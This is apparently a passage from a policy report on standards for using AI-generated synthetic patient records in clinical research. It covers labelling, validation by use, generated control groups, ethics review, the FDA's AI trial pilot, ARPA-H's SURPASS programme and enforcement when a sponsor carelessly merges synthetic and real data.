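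The case for labels is stronger when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose researchers share 1,000 tables, 100 of which are synthetic, and label 90 of the synthetic ones. The labels reduce the chance that a table without one is synthetic from 10% to 1.1% (10 of 910). However, the ten unlabelled synthetic tables may include the fabricated ones, so a missing label shouldn't reassure an editor who has a specific reason for suspicion.

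Labelling synthetic records protects researchers who combine datasets years later, when the people who made them have changed jobs. A column that marks rows as "generated" lets an analyst remove them with one command. Without the column, the analyst may have no way to separate them from real patients' records.

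## Applying these standards to generative AI in clinical research

Even when generated rows are clearly labeled, an analyst still has to decide whether to rely on them. How much evidence that takes depends on how the result will be used.

### Six uses and what each requires

The table below lists six uses of generated records, starting with the one on which least depends.

| Use | What the records claim about the world | Who is harmed if the claim is false |
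|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Real tables have these columns, formats and gaps | Programmers, who waste time |
| Planning a trial | Patients will vary and drop out about this much | The company and the volunteers, if the trial is the wrong size |
| Sharing data | Certain analyses would give the same answer on the real table, and nobody can learn a patient's secrets from this one | Researchers who rely on a wrong answer; patients whose privacy is lost |
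| Training a medical AI | Signs of disease look like this in real patients | Patients whom the AI misdiagnoses |
| Enlarging a control group | More untreated patients would have fared like this | Patients who later take a useless drug or miss a good one |
| Replacing a control group | The treated patients would have fared like this without the drug | The same patients, with no real controls to expose the mistake |

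Software, trial plans, shared data tables and medical AI that rely on synthetic data can all be checked against real patients before they affect anyone's treatment. A company that miscalculates how many patients its trial needs, for example, still has to run the trial. But if AI-generated control patients make a useless drug look effective, the claim may not be tested again until patients are already buying the drug.

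The next table sets out what should be enough for each use. "Rule" marks a binding legal requirement and "guidance" marks official advice, including drafts. "Inference" marks a requirement that no authority specifically imposes but that follows from the evidence on generators, fabrication and provenance.

| Use | Provenance | Validation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Right to use the source records (rule); program version (inference) | Run the finished software on some real records (inference) | "Synthetic, not evidence about patients" (inference) |
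| Planning a trial | The same, plus settings and seed (inference) | Compare the estimates with earlier trials (guidance) | Number of real patients behind the table (inference) |
| Sharing data | Right to use the source records (rule); list of filters (inference) | Simulated privacy attacks; repeat the main analyses on the real table (inference) | Machine-readable mark where Article 50 applies (rule); tested and untested uses (inference) |
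| Training a medical AI | Origin of the training and test data (guidance) | Separate test data (guidance), from real patients (inference) | Real and synthetic totals for each patient group (inference) |
| Enlarging a control group | Data on each real patient (rule); a record that lets a reviewer regenerate the rest (inference) | High-risk testing under M15 (guidance); margins of error that reflect the number of real patients (inference) | A mark on every generated row (inference) |
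| Replacing a control group | The same, plus access to the training patients' clinic notes (inference) | A valid comparison with a recognised kind of control (rule); high-risk testing under M15 (guidance) | A statement in the prescribing information that the trial had no real controls (inference) |

Synthetic records used for software testing need little proof of accuracy because mistakes do little harm. Medical Delta's *AI-generated patient records available for innovation research* (2025) describes a method Dutch researchers developed to let people build healthcare applications without private records. Developers should still test the finished application on some real records before a clinic relies on it, because a generator may leave out unusual entries that crash programs, such as a patient with two birth dates.

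A data holder can also limit a shared table's uses by contract. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, supplies synthetic datasets under an agreement that allows their use for training and for improving algorithms, according to *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation* (Hendricks-Sturrup, Emmott and Nafie, 2025), a policy brief from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy. Unlike a label, which can only advise, a contract can forbid researchers to use the table as a control group.

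*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, a report the MHRA published with the PHG Foundation, a British think tank, explains that synthetic data raise specific considerations in a regulatory submission, especially when they make up a substantial part of the evidence. Testing on real patients matters most here, because an AI trained and tested on output from the same generator could score well by learning the generator's mistakes.

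US law has no category for a generated control group. The FDA's regulation on "adequate and well-controlled" studies lists five kinds of control, four of which involve patients treated or observed in the same study. The fifth is a historical control, which can come from the "adequately documented" natural history of a disease in comparable patients. A company with generated controls would probably have to argue that they summarise such a history, and the FDA would want to see the real patients' records. The FDA can also waive parts of the regulation.

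### Three views of generated evidence

Doctors for America, a non-profit organisation of physicians and medical trainees, comes close to saying that generated records should never count as evidence that a treatment works. Its statement on a new federal programme, *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026), urges officials to "preserve human-derived evidence as the foundation of approval". It does not call for a ban, since it also asks for published validation criteria, which would be pointless if no model could qualify.

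Researchers would lose little under a complete ban, because a company with enough real records to train a good generator can usually analyse those records directly. If privacy rules prevent a hospital from releasing the records, the hospital can run the company's analysis and send back the results. A ban would also be easy to apply, because nobody would have to negotiate a risk rating. Doctors for America worries that without standards set in advance, political priorities could determine when a model replaces human data. This worry is reasonable, because the FDA reversed its position on uniQure's Huntington's therapy after two senior officials left.

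The ban would need careful wording, since regulators already accept imputed readings that nobody observed. It could forbid companies from counting a generated row as a patient, but allow them to fill gaps in a real patient's row and report the added uncertainty.

Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues argue that generated records may be acceptable if they are tested in proportion to the risk. They adapt the seven steps in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI, in effect replacing "model" with "synthetic dataset". SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, also calls for safeguards proportionate to the stakes, but says synthetic data cannot replace real-world evidence.

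Supporters of this approach can point out that regulators already rely on comparisons they can't fully verify. A ban based on where data came from would exclude data from a well-tested model but allow data from a registry that never recorded how ill its patients were. Alternatives are also needed. TU Dresden (2026), introducing a review of synthetic data in cancer research, notes that recruitment is especially difficult when a drug targets a small molecular subgroup. According to Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues, the MHRA wants to validate synthetic data for two uses, boosting sample sizes and serving as external control arms. Canada's Drug Agency has described the second use as a possibility when a placebo would be unethical.

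It is harder to find anyone who argues that open disclosure matters most and the scientific community can judge the rest. Randi Foraker and colleagues come closest by proposing that researchers and publishers develop reporting standards for synthetic data, but they do not say disclosure should be enough to get a drug approved.

There is still an argument for relying on disclosure. Regulators are slow, and the FDA has not finalized its draft guidance on AI after almost two years. Outside scientists can be much faster, as they were when they questioned the Surgisphere study, and anyone can rerun the FDA's simulated breast-imaging trial. Most uses of generated records never reach a drug regulator, so other scientists may be the only people who examine them.

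Supporters of all three views would require disclosure. Supporters of a ban and supporters of risk-based testing disagree about whether a model's success on past patients can justify trusting it in place of new patients. Supporters of open disclosure would leave the judgement to scientists after publication, while the other two groups want a regulator to decide before the drug goes on sale.

### A disease with 30 known patients

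Suppose a muscle disease has 30 known patients. Their scores on a movement scale fall each year, and the yearly change has a standard deviation of 6 points. A company has a drug that would reduce each patient's yearly decline by 4 points, a worthwhile benefit.

If a regulator bans generated records, the company could randomise all 30, with 15 in each group. The standard error of the drug's effect would be

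$$6\sqrt{\frac{1}{15}+\frac{1}{15}} = 2.19$$

and the trial would have only about a 42% chance of detecting the benefit. The drug would probably fail.

The company could also run a crossover trial, in which half the patients take the drug in the first year and the other half take it in the second. Each patient then serves as their own control. If a patient's changes in two successive years have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.10 points and the chance of success rises to about 94%. All the evidence comes from real people. The design doesn't work for a gene therapy or any other treatment whose effect continues into the second year, and patients who deteriorate quickly may not be able to wait a year for the drug.

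Under risk-based testing, the company could propose giving every patient the drug and generating the controls. The risk would be high because the model would be the only evidence of what happens without treatment. To validate the model, the company would have to compare the model's predictions with the outcomes of untreated patients whose data were not used to build it. Suppose the company trains the model on 20 patients' past records and keeps 10 for testing. Even if the prediction errors vary no more than the patients' yearly changes, the company could measure the model's average error only to within about 4 points, which is the drug's entire benefit. Measuring it to within 1 point would take about 140 patients, more than four times as many as exist.

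So an honest risk assessment would also rule out the generated controls, but it would allow a model with less influence on the result. The company could randomise the 30 patients and use predictions, perhaps from a model of a related disease, as a covariate. If the predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.5, the chance of detecting the benefit would rise from 42% to about 53%. The gain is modest, but a poor model would do little harm.

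Open disclosure works worst here, because other scientists have no new patients on whom to repeat the study and the company can't safely publish its training data. Suppose each of the 30 patients is equally likely to have any of the 100 combinations of two sexes, ten age bands and five regions. The chance that no other patient shares a given patient's combination is 0.99²⁹, or 75%, so about 22 of the 30 would be unique on these three facts. A neighbour who knew one of those 22 could use the three facts to find that patient's row in the data and read the rest of it.

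For a common disease, the two stricter views could lead to different decisions. If a company tested its generator against 30 finished trials and found it reliably accurate, risk-based testing might allow generated controls that a ban would exclude. But a company studying a common disease can usually recruit real controls. Companies most need generated patients for rare diseases, which have too few real patients to test the generator.

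### Studies that skip ethics review

Before a study starts, an independent ethics board normally reviews how the study could affect participants' rights, safety and welfare. In September 2025 *Nature* reported that some research centres in the United States, Canada and Italy were waiving this review for studies that use synthetic data instead of patients' records. The journal discussed the practice in an editorial, *Synthetic data can benefit medical research*.

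The centres reason that the generated records contain no real or traceable patient information. In the United States, the main research ethics regulation, the Common Rule, protects living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use, and a generated record describes no living person. American researchers can also often analyse real records without ethics review if nobody can identify the patients, so it would be odd to be stricter about synthetic ones.

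This reasoning is sound only if the table protects the patients behind it. Some generators memorise patients, and Susser and colleagues warn that a table can also reveal how a trait is distributed in a small subgroup, which could let somebody draw conclusions about its members. When WashU Medicine, the medical school of Washington University in St. Louis, announced synthetic records for its researchers in 2021, it described them in the headline as "without patient-privacy concerns", which is too confident as a general description. Susser and colleagues add that it is unclear whether creating or using synthetic data counts as human-subjects research under the Common Rule.

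Another objection is that synthetic data can harm groups. Susser and colleagues give the example of a life insurer that raises a person's premium because it wrongly believes the person resembles people who developed a dangerous condition. The insurer doesn't need to identify anyone in the data to do this. Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues make the same point about genetic data, where a synthetic table may hide each individual but still show that people who share a genetic variant have a higher disease risk.

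Restoring ethics review would not necessarily solve this problem. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they weigh. A board could therefore review the insurer's dataset thoroughly and still have no authority to object to higher premiums. Susser and colleagues suggest involving the communities that a dataset could affect, for instance by showing them a proposal before the work begins, but admit that these communities may be hard to identify.

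The hospital that trains the generator handles real patients' records, so somebody independent should check its permission to use them, its privacy tests and the possible harm to groups. If the synthetic table passes, a second review for every student who downloads it would achieve little. A board should look again if a researcher plans to combine the table with other data, which could make patients easier to identify, or if the source group is as small as the 30 patients with the muscle disease.

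Consent is a separate problem. Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues ask whether patients should be able to choose whether a hospital uses their de-identified records to generate synthetic ones, and whether they would understand the request. They wrote in June 2025 that the field had not developed or widely shared good practices for ethics boards. Since then, no American regulator appears to have settled whether the Common Rule covers synthetic data, so each institution still decides for itself.

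### The FDA's proposed pilot for early trials

In April 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a pilot programme for AI in early-phase trials, which first test a drug's safety and dose in people. *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) suggests that AI might help companies recruit patients, choose doses, monitor safety and decide sooner whether to continue. The deputy chief medical officer in the Commissioner's office would coordinate the pilot, and the agency would apply its 2025 draft guidance on AI.

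The notice does not mention synthetic data, but it raises a closely related question about the pilot. To find out whether AI speeds up trials, the FDA needs to know how the same trials would have gone without it. The FDA asks whether to compare them with past trials, with current trials that don't use AI, or with simulations. If the companies that volunteer are better organised than most, their trials might have been faster anyway. The FDA could reduce this problem by randomly choosing which eligible applicants join in the first year and comparing them with the rest.

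The agency also asks how to measure agreement between decisions made with AI and those made the traditional way. Agreement is easy to measure but proves little, because doctors and an AI could agree on a dose that is too high. The FDA would learn more by following the trials to see which doses were safe.

In May the FDA (2026) extended the comment period past the original 29 May deadline. Companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the pilot's objectives and set up a governance structure with specific metrics and goals, and suggested aligning the pilot with other regulators' approaches, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. These requests are sensible because the FDA lists many things in its notice that AI might improve without choosing among them. A pilot on recruitment would provide almost no evidence about whether a model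 can choose a safe dose. The proposal is separate from the FDA's Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot, for which the FDA (2026) began accepting applications in September.

### SURPASS and three related projects

On 30 September, HHS (2026) launched a much more ambitious programme, SURPASS (Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials). ARPA-H, the health department's agency for high-risk research, will run it. *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the department is considering ending traditional trial phases. It wants drug development to become "a continuous learning system rather than a sequence of disconnected trials".

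Teams that include a drug company will compete for up to five years of funding and support. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) lists three technical goals: trials that have no separate phases and need fewer patients, analysis of data as they arrive, and automation. Teams will probably include companies that predict a drug's effects by computer, as BioinvestGPT does. The programme manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens there was no reason the programme could not aim to cut development costs by 90% and timelines by at least half.

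ARPA-H announced three smaller projects at the same time. They aim to open more trial sites, build national infrastructure for trial data, and help patients with complex cancers use their own data. The infrastructure project could reduce demand for generated controls, since a company that can find well-documented real patients has less reason to generate synthetic ones.

Doctors for America objected within a week. It said the public had not been told how much money was involved, or how anyone would validate the models and audit AI systems that report side effects. It also warned that replacing human controls with simulated information, or enrolling fewer people, could hide harms until a drug was in wide use.

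The warning applies most to rare side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one of every 500 people, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one case. With 300 people, the chance is about 45%. Simulated patients would develop liver failure only if the programmers had included the cause, and for a new side effect nobody knows the cause yet.

However, a programme can reduce the number of patients it needs without simulating any. In a platform trial, several drugs share one control group. Testing four drugs in separate trials, each with 100 treated patients and 100 controls, takes 800 people. Sharing one control group of 100 reduces the total to 500, with the same 400 treated patients. If most of the reduction in SURPASS comes from sharing controls, much of the criticism about simulated controls will not apply.

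Fedyukina said the FDA had helped plan SURPASS and there would be no "surprises for regulators". She also said the programme would have to produce blueprints and standards for other American trials. Publishing the validation criteria before choosing the winning teams would answer much of Doctors for America's complaint and make it harder to relax a standard after a favoured model fails it.

### Recommendations from Duke-Margolis, SYNTHIA and BDVA

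Besides adapting the FDA's seven steps, Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues recommend tagging synthetic elements in mixed datasets and attaching a "data card", a structured summary of a dataset's origin, contents and intended use. They also recommend that researchers confirm any promising result from a synthetic table in real data that was not used to generate the table. This last recommendation is the most valuable, because repeating the analysis on the source data could reproduce a coincidence that the generator had copied.

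The seven steps don't specifically include reporting how many real patients' data were used to generate the synthetic patients, although a correct margin of error depends on that number. Adding it to the data card would take one line.

SYNTHIA describes synthetic data as "a governed public capability, not a technical shortcut" and calls for validation, clear accountability and transparency. It plans a series of policy papers on topics including synthetic control arms and differences between EU countries. The principles are sound but general, and a drug company would still need guidance on how much validation is enough for a synthetic control arm.

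In September 2025 the healthcare group of BDVA, the European data and AI association, published *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a white paper by Yalic and other contributors that calls for shared benchmarks, clearer laws and "sandboxes" where developers can try out new methods under supervision. A shared benchmark would be particularly useful because developers now choose their own tests. It could include finished trials with clear benefits, clear failures and borderline results, and score each generator on its false positives as well as on how realistic its patients look. An independent body would need to keep some of the trials secret so that developers could not tune their generators to pass.

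### Who could enforce these proposals

Most of these organisations can only give advice. Their proposals would take effect only if a body that controls funding, publication or approval adopted them.

| Proposal | Who could enforce it | What that body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Never count generated records as evidence of benefit | FDA, EMA and MHRA | Refuse to approve the drug |
| Test in proportion to model risk | The same regulators | Reject the model for that use or ask for more evidence |
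| Rely on open disclosure | Journals and research funders | Retract papers or withhold grants |
| Review the ethics of generating a table | Hospitals and universities | Refuse access to the source records |
| Publish SURPASS's validation criteria | ARPA-H | Make payment depend on meeting them |
| Use BDVA's benchmarks | Regulators and funders that adopt them | Require a minimum score |

Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues point out that no American authority specifically supervises synthetic data. They expect courts to handle complaints about harm under existing laws, such as the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. A healthcare provider that relies on a discriminatory algorithm could face penalties under that ban. But a patient would first have to discover that a synthetic dataset was involved, which is unlikely if nobody labelled it.

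### When a sponsor is careless

Suppose a contractor generates 900 control patients so that a drug company can test its analysis software. The file isn't labeled as synthetic, and a programmer merges it with the records of 100 real registry patients. The company then tells the FDA that all 1,000 are real. Nobody meant to deceive anyone, but the application contains a false statement that makes the evidence for the drug look much stronger than it is.

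The FDA can refuse an application that contains "an untrue statement of a material fact", and can withdraw an approval for the same reason. Neither requires proof of intent. Under its Application Integrity Policy, the agency can also suspend its review of a company's applications while it checks whether the data are reliable. The procedures for that policy cover patterns of errors caused by negligence or poor systems. A single bad data merge might not be a pattern, but inspectors would probably look for others.

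Personal penalties are harder to impose. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone knowingly and wilfully made the false statement. The HHS rule on research misconduct requires at least recklessness, and may not apply if the company paid for the trial itself. The FDA can disqualify investigators who run trials at clinics, but this power doesn't cover a programmer at the company's headquarters. The European Union goes further against companies, and can fine the holder of an EU-wide drug authorisation up to 5% of its EU turnover for intentionally or negligently giving inaccurate information in an application.

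It makes sense to treat the data and the people differently. The 900 rows have to be removed whatever the company intended, because patients face the same risk from an honest mistake as from fraud. If the 100 real controls alone can't support the application, the FDA should refuse it. This is no harsher than what the company would have faced without the mistake.

The penalty should depend on what the company did to prevent the mistake and how it responded. A company that discovers the merge, reports it and resubmits the analysis within a week has shown that its controls work, although they caught the error late. A company that ignored a programmer's question about the extra rows has a much weaker claim that the error was honest. If a supplier sold the generated rows as real patients, the supplier deserves most of the blame, but the company still had to check what it bought. In this case,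 counting the patients would have revealed the problem, because the company's contract with the registry covered 100 patients and its application contained 1,000.
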